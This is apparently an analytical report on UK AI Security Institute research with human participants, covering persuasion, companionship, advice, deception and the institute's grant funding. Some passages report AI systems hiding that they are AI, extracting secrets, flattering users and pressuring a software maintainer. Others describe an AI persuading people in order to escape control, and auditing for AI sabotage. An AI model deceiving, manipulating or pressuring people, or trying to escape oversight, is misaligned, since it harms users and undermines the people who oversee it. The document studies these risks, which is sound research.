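Two other findings in the paper make the separation between attitudes and action more believable. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing petition signatures. Attitudes moved most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose most among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and getting supporters to the polls. If they are right, the techniques that worked best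 in the Science study may not be the ones to worry about when a campaign wants donations or turnout.

The authors acknowledge that the actions took little effort and that participants were again paid to talk to the AI, at about £12 an hour. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people may be more willing to do it when a study has just asked them to. The contest with human persuaders included a similar test, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another £1, and the earlier conversations with AI or canvassers had no detectable effect on how much people gave.

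### Chatbots and search engines before an election

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied the more common case, where people ask a chatbot about politics and it has not been told to persuade them.

The researchers began with a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, which the researchers equate to 13% of eligible voters. In response to another question, about where people had found out about politics, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television. The true share is therefore uncertain, and the researchers sensibly say "as many as" 13%.

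In a later experiment, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each person researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and then rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics showed how far ratings changed without research.

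Doing research made participants believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. Both groups also moved slightly towards progressive opinions after their research, by similar amounts, so the shift was not specific to chatbots.

"Almost the same" is a fair description of the estimates, but the experiment does not quite prove that the tools are equivalent. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved knowledge by 0.26. Chatbot users gained 0.02 more than people using search, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends beyond the differences the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible, which were up to 0.05 in either direction. Chatbot users could have gained roughly a third less than people using search,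 or half more.

A second experiment, with 1,711 people, compared an ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or sycophantic. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people believed. This does not contradict the Science study, because the two measured different things. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so it may have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, leaving average knowledge unchanged. It was also compared with another chatbot that supplied information, while the control group in the Science study had no persuasive conversation.

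In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems reasonable for the chatbots of 2024. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one election, four issues and short sessions, and left out models known for political bias. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results and many chatbots search the web, so it would be hard to compare the two in the same way today.

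### Who did the work, and what the money bought

Social scientists led the *Science* study. Hackenburg was a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute and a research scientist at AISI. His co-lead, Ben Tappin, worked in the psychology and behavioural science department of the London School of Economics. Luke Hewitt was in Stanford's sociology department, and Hause Lin and David Rand were at MIT's business school. Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute also took part. Rand and Summerfield were the senior authors.

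Hackenburg and Hewitt helped plan the experiments, train the models and analyse the results. Their findings bear on a long-running debate in political psychology about whether facts can change minds or whether people mostly defend their own group's views.

As far as the paper shows, the government paid for most of this research. The paper lists AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as a funder, and the team trained models on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. Tappin also had a fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity. AISI supported the contest with human persuaders. The voters study had a different mix of authors, most of them from AISI and others from the government's AI policy directorate, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, whose Claude was one of the chatbots tested. A Civil Service ethics committee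 approved the study with reference number 00001, which suggests the government was still setting up procedures for this kind of research.

No published budget shows what the Science study cost. If participants spent 15 minutes each and were paid £12 an hour, the rate in the later experiments, their fees would have come to about £230,000, or £3 each. Even with staff and computing costs added, the study would have cost far less per participant than Active Site's laboratory trial, so persuasion research is a cheap way for a government to run very large studies.

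The experiments had to be large to compare 19 models and eight sets of instructions, and to show that personalisation has an effect of less than half a point. Hackenburg and Margetts had already written a paper on political microtargeting with language models in 2023, so AISI did not create this line of research. AISI turned an existing academic interest into a much larger programme, and justified that programme by the risk of political manipulation.

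The project gave public money and an unusual amount of control to only a small group of social scientists. Hackenburg and Summerfield co-wrote all four studies, and Tappin and Hewitt each co-wrote three. They took part as AISI employees or as collaborators with its staff, and none of the papers mentions a competition open to other researchers.

Other social scientists also have limited access to the data this money paid for. The teams have published their analysis code and the data behind their results, but AISI does not share most of the conversations with outsiders. It wants to protect participants' privacy and fears that someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive AI.

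## Experiments on AI companionship, deception and advice

UK AISI has studied people who treat a chatbot as a friend or adviser, or who don't know that they are talking to one. This work began with a poll in March 2024, when the institute and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 British adults how human-like chatbots should be (AI Security Institute, *Should AI systems behave like people?*, 2024). Half of them saw each statement in the opposite wording, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

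Respondents objected most consistently to relationships with AI. About 65% opposed people forming them even if this relieved loneliness, while 17% disagreed with that view. Chatbots expressing joy or loneliness were unwelcome to 61%, although most did not mind one saying it was "happy to help". In customer service, 68% wanted to know whether they were dealing with a person.

About a third of the respondents had never used a chatbot and had to imagine what they were judging. AISI mentioned fraud and manipulation as risks of human-like AI, but it ran the survey mainly to give citizens a say in what counts as safe, rather than leave that decision to researchers and policymakers alone.

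*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an AISI survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted in spring 2025 before an experiment. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, and most users relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

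In its trends report, the AI Security Institute reported the 33% as "over a third" of UK citizens. Even 33% may be a little high. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it consisted of Prolific users who had signed up for a month of talking to AI, and heavy AI users were about 11 times more likely to have sought this kind of conversation. The figure is compatible with the 2024 poll, since someone can ask ChatGPT for comfort without thinking of it as a relationship.

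### How the companionship trial varied a model's warmth

To study how such conversations affect people over time, Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Instructing a model to be warm is unreliable because a user can tell it to stop. In simulated tests, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

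The researchers therefore changed the model's internal processing. As a language model works, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues assembled thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply tried to build a relationship and the other avoided it. From these they trained another list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

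steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model is steered. At +1 the model joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Requests to change style moved even strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the team used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

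The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five doses between −1 and +1. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In total, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 started and 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

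Both exposure groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so comparisons between a month of use and a single conversation are weaker than comparisons between doses.

### Liking, wanting and wellbeing

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) for a month with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

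| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
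| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

People found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank over the month, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. They came to find the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year. Kirk and colleagues suspect this trend arises because developers train models on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

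Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and the researchers' main claim is that participants came to like the AI less while wanting it more. The evidence for declining liking is strong. The main measure of wanting was a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose in every group, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a paid task. It rose slightly faster with warmer models, but the p-value was 0.045, just under the team's threshold of 0.05. The overall difference in sadness between warm and cold models is much more certain, as is the difference in people's intentions to seek AI companionship.

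Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single conversation. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards.

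Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants. The researchers call this a dependency profile, and estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate was one for every 11 when they compared warm models and personal topics with cold models and policy topics. "Dependency" is a strong word, because the researchers classified people only by whether their estimated trends in wanting and liking went up or down. The published summary of Gausen's talk describes the pattern as "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues more cautiously suggest in the paper that the greater risk for most people may be time taken away from healthier activities.

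Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so warm models are unlikely to have been much better or worse for participants' emotional health than cold ones.

It is harder to say whether talking to AI is better than not talking to it, because the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to go without AI. The closest comparison is with the people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as that group, while those who debated policy did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time people could spend on something more beneficial. The policy result is a little surprising, and the difference could reflect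 who joined which study.

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. On tests of flattery and agreement, its score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but some of the apparent effect of warmth may still be due to flattery.

The results come from a general-population sample paid to talk to an older model, and may not hold for lonely people who seek out a companion or for products built to help them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial among American college students, found some benefits from Sunnie, a chatbot designed to improve wellbeing.

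Kirk and colleagues ran the companionship trial out of concern for users' wellbeing, citing lawsuits over the deaths of young users and fears of emotional dependence. They mention security mainly when remarking on how willing participants were to disclose personal information. The trial also crossed disciplines in an unusual way, since Kirk trained the models, programmed the interface, managed the data collection and analysed the results.

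### Following a chatbot's advice

AISI's other large wellbeing study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), looked at what people do after asking for help. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults in July 2025. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. These participants were split into eight groups, and the model's instructions for each group differed in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific advice and included the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked about hobbies instead.

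Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Personal details raised this rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two changes made no detectable difference. GPT-4o also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them.

People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following even advice that an AI graded as high-stakes more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that developers should build in safeguards rather than rely on users' discretion.

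That recommendation may be right, but participants may also have had good reason to trust the advice. A second model checked every message and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. By the team's count, 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would have rejected bad advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications.

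The count of harmful messages is uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues trained the filter on ratings by clinicians, counsellors and career coaches, who often disagreed about what was harmful. The team dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, which probably made the filter look more accurate than it would be on borderline advice.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been more motivated to change something, or more inclined to report good results to the researchers. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, which matters because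 in the British medical trial many users failed to use correct information a model had just given them.

The advice trial and the study of chatbots and voters have the same Civil Service approval number, 00001, so the approval probably covers a whole programme of research. That would make it easier for the institute to start new experiments.

AI companies have begun to run similar trials. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it changed mostly with repeated use, whichever version they had, though personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. This broadly fits the British trials, where memory had little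 effect on attachment and personal details raised advice-following by only four points. In a pilot with 119 people, the DeepMind team noticed that the model made some conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study.

### Flattery

Given its interest in sycophancy, AISI has published relatively little evidence on the subject from human participants. Its April 2026 paper *Ask Don't Tell* reports that the way users phrase their input changes how sycophantic a model is, but AISI's summary of the paper does not mention participants.

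In the advice trial, an AI grader's overall sycophancy score for each conversation did not predict whether the participant followed the advice. When the researchers looked at individual kinds of sycophancy, flattery and seeking the user's approval did predict it. This result is tentative because they had not planned the analysis and had not deliberately varied flattery.

Researchers outside the institute have done more direct experiments, two of which Akbulut and colleagues describe. In one, by Myra Cheng and others, flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in personal conflicts. In the other, by Lujain Ibrahim and others, flattery over a longer period affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. Dan Jurafsky, who worked with Cheng, called sycophancy "a safety issue" in an article from Stanford University (2026) and said it needs regulation. Cheng worried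 that people would lose the social skills they need for uncomfortable situations. Both researchers are concerned about harm to users and the people around them, so this is research on wellbeing even when it is described as safety research.

### The deception game

The deception experiments are much more closely related to security. In the chat game that AISI planned in May 2025, a questioner interviews a target, who may have been told to lie, and then guesses the target's gender. Either player may be an AI.

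Gausen said in a December 2025 talk that human participants had an added incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. They therefore had to judge whether they were talking to an AI before deciding how much to reveal. An AI could succeed by passing for a person, by asking clever questions, or both.

About 16,000 people took part in games of this kind, and Gausen reported that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information from them. If human questioners faced the same targets, the result is surprising, because people who recognised the AI should have told it less than they told a human. But Gausen gave no success rates, and the institute had not posted about the game on its blog by late October 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage was, which models had it or how the human comparison worked.

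It is also unclear how much of this was deception, which Gausen defines as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. That covers an AI that pretends to be human, but not one that gets an answer through patient questioning. Either skill would be useful to a fraudster or a spy, so the security reason holds even if "deception" is a loose label.

### Whether AI admits to being AI

A related study, the AI Security Institute's *RealityTest*, came out in June 2026. It measures whether models tell the truth when a user asks if they are human. People took part in preparing the test, which covered 17 text models and 6 speech models.

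AISI first surveyed 500 British adults about when they had been unsure whether they were talking to an AI. It then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary situations and asked how they would find out. These participants typed or spoke 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), suggested a video call or requested a cupcake recipe, which an AI would be more likely than a human stranger to supply.

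In *RealityTest* (2026), text models that were asked directly disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. How people phrased the question explained more of the variation than which model they asked. Adding a single instruction never to admit to being AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. According to the paper, an earlier test of speech models by Gausen and colleagues had relied on a small set of artificial questions in English. The questions people wrote about identity were much more inventive than machine-generated ones.

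Participants supplied the material for a test that developers can now repeat on new models without recruiting anyone. But the study did not measure whether a model's evasions fooled people or what harm followed.

AISI gave fraud, impersonation and misplaced trust in advice as reasons for the work. Among survey participants who had been unsure about an AI's identity, 90% described commercial settings such as customer service. Most cases are therefore closer to consumer protection than to national security, though the rarer scams and fake dating profiles could do more damage.

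### Productivity at work

AISI's February 2026 pilot study of workplace productivity examined how much AI improves ordinary workers' performance, to inform economic policy rather than to assess a threat. A large improvement would be good news, whereas in an uplift trial, which also measures how much AI improves people's performance, it would be a warning.

The pilot is a small sign that government may value the institute's ability to measure what people do with AI even when safety is not the issue. That could help behavioural researchers keep their jobs if interest in a particular threat fades, but it could also take them away from safety research.

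### Is human influence neglected?

In her talk, Gausen called AI's influence on people "somewhat under-discussed and under-researched" in AI safety and alignment. She argued that the topic is urgent because reports already link AI to suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, while researchers still understand little about cause and effect. She also called it foundational, since an AI might have to persuade someone to help before it could escape human control or copy itself out of a company's computers.

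Gausen was speaking to other AI safety researchers and looking for collaborators, so she had an interest in making this case. She still has a point about methods, since by her account the most common tests of influence are automated and involve no people.

Kirk and Summerfield take the argument further in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, where alignment includes respect for people's psychological needs, their long-term autonomy and their relationships with each other. On that view, the companionship trial is alignment research even without a link to a security threat.

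The institute's leaders have put more weight on security. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026 and a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, told The New York Times that AI's mimicry of human behaviour was a major fear. The incident in which a model pressured a software maintainer gives some support to Gausen's second argument. But neither the companionship trial nor the advice trial has shown that a user attached to an AI would do something dangerous for it.

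Kirk's trial collected some data on a milder version of that question. Each week, participants discussed moral dilemmas with their AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

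## Public grants for systemic safety and alignment

UK AISI also funds outside researchers. Two of its grant programmes, the Systemic Safety Grants (awarded in April 2025) and the Alignment Project (first grants awarded in February 2026), invited research on people who rely on AI or supervise it. Most of the projects that AISI and the grantees have described study AI systems, and only a few clearly study people.

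### What the systemic call asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Systemic Safety Grants, its first grant scheme, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It defined systemic AI safety as work on the risks that arise when society uses AI, beyond the capabilities of any one model. On misinformation, for example, AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* listed helping people trust legitimate content as in scope, but not training a model to state fewer falsehoods.

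This left plenty of room for studies of people. According to the call, research on AI in education, healthcare and finance would require understanding the human and social side of each sector. The call was aimed at researchers in Britain but welcomed foreign partners, and it favoured teams of academics, companies and civil society groups.

One suggested topic was over-reliance on AI. AISI used the term both for many people or infrastructure companies acting on wrong outputs and for the same users being unprepared when a system suddenly stops working. It was also interested in under-reliance, where people use AI too little.

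AISI gave one detailed example, on legal and medical advice. It said earlier research had concentrated on benchmarks such as MedQA and LegalBench, which test what a model can do. Public bodies and industry associations did not know how many people used AI for such advice. They also had no standard measure of how much reliance is appropriate, and no scenarios for how heavy use would affect the two professions. The British medical trial later supported AISI's criticism of benchmarks by showing that exam questions poorly predict what people get out of a model.

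Researchers could measure reliance on AI by giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect AI advice and recording how often they follow each kind. Someone who followed 90% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice would be trusting nearly all of it, but could still have a high overall success rate if the AI was usually right. The call was not limited to experiments. Its suggestions also included monitoring how people use AI and building quantitative scenarios like those in climate science, so an applicant could study reliance without recruiting participants.

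### Sorting the 20 systemic projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 300 grant applications, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 external reviewers narrowed them to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. AISI chose 20 projects, and each could receive up to £200,000 for about a year's work.

The table groups the projects by their titles and the themes AISI listed when it announced them. A project counts as studying people if its title or themes concern people's skills, training or decisions. It counts as studying AI systems if the subject is a model, a tool, data or computing infrastructure. The remaining projects deal with institutions or whole sectors, and could include interviews, surveys or experiments.

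| Main subject | Projects | Disciplines suggested | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 10 | Computer science and engineering, with some philosophy and policy research | Agents that operate computers, cooperation between agents, synthetic data for self-driving cars |
| People | 3 | Human factors and the study of work | Operators' skills, training for union workers, decisions in local government |
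| Institutions or sectors | 7 | Healthcare, law, safety engineering, security policy and others | Courts, hospitals, hazardous industries, learning from AI incidents |

By this rule, three of the 20 projects clearly study people, and the projects in the last row could bring the total to as many as ten. None of the titles mentions an experiment or psychology. AISI named the project leads but not their fields, so a psychologist may well be leading a project on, for example, how organisations investigate accidents.

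The clearest case is a partnership between King's College London and two companies, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics. It appears to be the project that AISI described as studying how automation affects operators' skills. This is a classic subject in human factors, the study of how people perform when operating or supervising technical systems. A crew that rarely steers by hand may do it badly when the automation fails. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London looked at what workplaces can do about the risks of AI, and a team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin studied AI in the public sector.

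AISI did not publish the size of each award. The maximum was £200,000, so the three projects received at most £600,000 in total, much less than Active Site's laboratory trial cost.

Over-reliance does not appear in any title, but two awards fall in the sectors AISI had used as its example. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, worked on the oversight of language models in clinics, and Ulster University worked on AI agents in judicial decisions. Either project could include tests of whether doctors or judges trust the output too much. AISI had made over-reliance a priority for its own Societal Resilience team, so it may have seen less need to fund others to study it.

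Any participants in these projects would mostly be workers who use or supervise AI. The projects address the risk that AI fails or misleads people in ordinary use, without an attacker. Uplift trials do not cover this risk, which is a broader reason for studying people than biological weapons or elections.

### The rest of the systemic money

Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, put the scheme's total budget at £8.5 million and the first allocation at £4 million. The smaller figure matches 20 awards of £200,000. Under the call, AISI would promote the most promising solutions in "future phases". No second phase seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether AISI spent the other £4.5 million, moved it to another programme or gave it up.

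The 20 projects should have finished by about mid-2026. There seems to be no public account of their combined findings, so it is hard to say whether the three studies of people produced anything the others could not.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. It offered universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000, about the same as a systemic safety grant, for work on security problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to get past safeguards. Studies of people could qualify if they addressed one of these problems, but the payment terms would have been awkward for them. AISI normally paid at the end of a project, after approving a final report, while a team running an experiment has to pay participants as it goes. AISI could agree to part payments, but only for work already done.

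### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, or about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI later used for its own contribution. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's money, however, would cover projects lasting more than a year.

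By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The governments of Britain, Canada and Australia contributed, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Other backers included Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and several smaller funds and investors. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's share as $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

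OpenAI said its money would pay for more projects that had already passed review and would not influence selection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more influence over which projects were funded. It assessed every application, helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. AISI also lists seven expert advisers who guide the research focus. Most work in computer science or AI, and one, Marcelo Mattar of New York University, is a professor of psychology and neural science.

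Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get help from AISI's alignment researchers and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which the UK government announced at the launch. The credits are much less useful for studies that need human participants, such as 500 people to judge a debate, than for training models.

### The cognitive science strand

The UK AI Security Institute organised its research agenda by discipline so that a mathematician or an economist could go straight to the relevant problems. *Cognitive Science*, part of that agenda, asked for research on the human side of alignment. It named Irving and Askell's 2019 paper, which had called for social scientists, as the inspiration for some of its questions. By 2025, a government programme was offering social scientists up to £1 million each.

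Much of the strand concerns what AISI calls systematic human error, the risk that a model inherits its raters' biases. Irving and Askell had also worried about this risk. AISI describes a situation in which people, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, rate an answer, a piece of code or an action by a model that knows more than they do. The quality of the output could in principle be known but is hard to judge immediately.

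The word "systematic" is important because independent errors tend to cancel out. If seven raters judge an answer separately and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 71% of the time. But if a common misconception makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 29% of the time, and adding raters will make the training signal worse.

AISI therefore asked when pooling judgements helps. One idea is to give more weight to confident raters, which works only if they are right more often. Another is to let raters discuss an answer before they vote. AISI also asked whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth collecting less training data, and which questions people should ask a model to find out whether it is wrong. People may also ignore a helpful AI assistant or follow it uncritically, so researchers would need to measure both.

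The strand also invited researchers to test whole methods of supervision on people. As Irving and Askell had suggested, people can stand in for AI systems that are not yet good enough to play their part. Earlier experiments at OpenAI had found that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. One proposed remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent. This is easy with software, but a human debater cannot be returned to an earlier state of mind, so AISI asked for careful experimental designs that come close. It also wanted researchers to test prover–estimator debate, a newer method that was meant to address the problem of hard-to-locate flaws but existed only in theory at that point.

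The third subject was human auditing, which is part of the field AISI's own Control team works in. Automatic filters would flag suspicious behaviour by an AI system, and a person would usually confirm it before anyone took major action. AISI wanted trials of how well people do this, both with and without AI tools. Auditors may not know the code they are reading, and nearly everything they see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert.

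That last difficulty is also a problem for the experiment. If 100 programmers each reviewed 50 changes to a program, and one change in 1,000 contained sabotage, the whole trial would include about five cases of sabotage, far too few to compare two auditing methods. Researchers could plant more, but then participants would find it easier to pay attention than real auditors would. AISI asked for ways around the attention problem but did not say how an affordable trial should reproduce it.

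This strand is the clearest public offer so far to fund oversight experiments. AISI's own plans to study human reviewers were rather tentative, and it may have hoped that outside researchers would do the work instead.

### Which projects won

The first round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It said the winners covered fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more", so it presumably funded at least one project in the cognitive science strand. The announcement does not break down awards or funding by field.

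AISI described three of the projects, and the winners' institutions described six more. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, described two awarded to its researchers. Stanford's department of management science and engineering (Stanford MS&E) reported another two in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) each describe one. The table applies the same rule to these nine projects as to the systemic grants.

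| Project | Discipline suggested | Studies people? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system designed to be safe and to explain its reasoning (LawZero) | Machine learning | No |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems (Yale and MIT) | Economics | No |
| More predictable training methods (Stanford) | Machine learning | No |
| Correcting misaligned behaviour during training (Amii) | Statistics | No |
| Rare failures in language models (Amii) | Statistics | No |
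| *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment* (Stanford) | Mathematics | No |
| *(Mis)aligned Preferences* (Stanford) | Statistics | Unclear |
| *Designing Human-AI Interactions* (Toulouse and Northwestern) | Economics | Unclear |
| Whether models notice that they are being tested (Tübingen) | Machine learning | No |

None of the nine clearly plans to collect data from people, though the two unclear cases concern human judgement. *(Mis)aligned Preferences* asks what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, which is close to AISI's worry about biased raters. But its leader, John Duchi, is a statistician and electrical engineer, and a study like this can be entirely mathematical. The Toulouse project is about trust between people and AI, and its two leaders are economists. The economists at Yale and MIT will also consider how an AI adapts to its users over time, but they will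 model those users mathematically.

Little can be inferred about the other 51 awards from these nine. Even if ten of the 60 had gone to experiments on people, a random sample of nine would miss all ten about one time in six. The nine are also a selective sample, since AISI picked three to show the programme's range and the other six come from institutions that chose to publicise their success. It is still a little surprising that AISI's three examples of a multidisciplinary programme did not include cognitive science.

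The money is just as hard to divide, because the awards vary a great deal. An even split of £27 million over 60 projects would be £450,000 each. The two Amii projects receive C$165,000 each for a year, with an option to extend for another, while the Tübingen grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the Amii projects and two other Canadian projects as the country's contribution. It is also unclear whether the first round used all of the money. In February AISI said that £27 million was "available" for alignment research, but by August it said on its website that the round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

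### What an oversight experiment involves

The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues are an example of how researchers can study AISI's questions, although their project is not among the publicly described awards. The team, mostly based at Argentine universities, tested several of the ideas in the cognitive science strand and cites AISI among those who had suggested using more than one judge.

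To study people who start out wrong, the researchers needed topics on which a misconception would lead to further mistakes. They chose ten little-known developments in science and technology and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. For example, American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably believe that the policy only supported exploratory research. The researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with the correct general belief and half with the false one.

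Each judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate in which each AI had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. At the pay rate in the British persuasion experiments, paying 507 people for 15 minutes each would cost about £1,500, a tiny part of even the smallest Alignment Project grant. Most of the money would go to salaries. A trial of auditing would cost more because it needs programmers.

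Judges were more accurate after a debate, and those who were very confident afterwards were more often right, which gives some support to weighting raters by confidence. To test whether a debate corrects the underlying misconception, the researchers also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence that it did. The percentages fit a group of 89 people, which would be too small to detect an eight-point gain reliably.

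Discussion between judges may be riskier than voting. In the multi-judge tests, which used language models as well as people, judges in the minority on panels of similar members gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. On diverse panels, they gave up wrong answers more often.

The best argument for paying human participants comes from the tests in which language models judged alone. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not quite statistically significant. A developer who tested a debate method only on AI judges could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how it works with people, and the conclusion might depend on which model they used.

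### First results and the missing second round

The Alignment Project's grants are recent, and some last two years, so few results are due yet. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), concerns a stage of model training and credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Experiments on people need ethical approval and recruitment before they can start, so even if the first papers were all about models, that would be little evidence of how much human-participant research the project funds.

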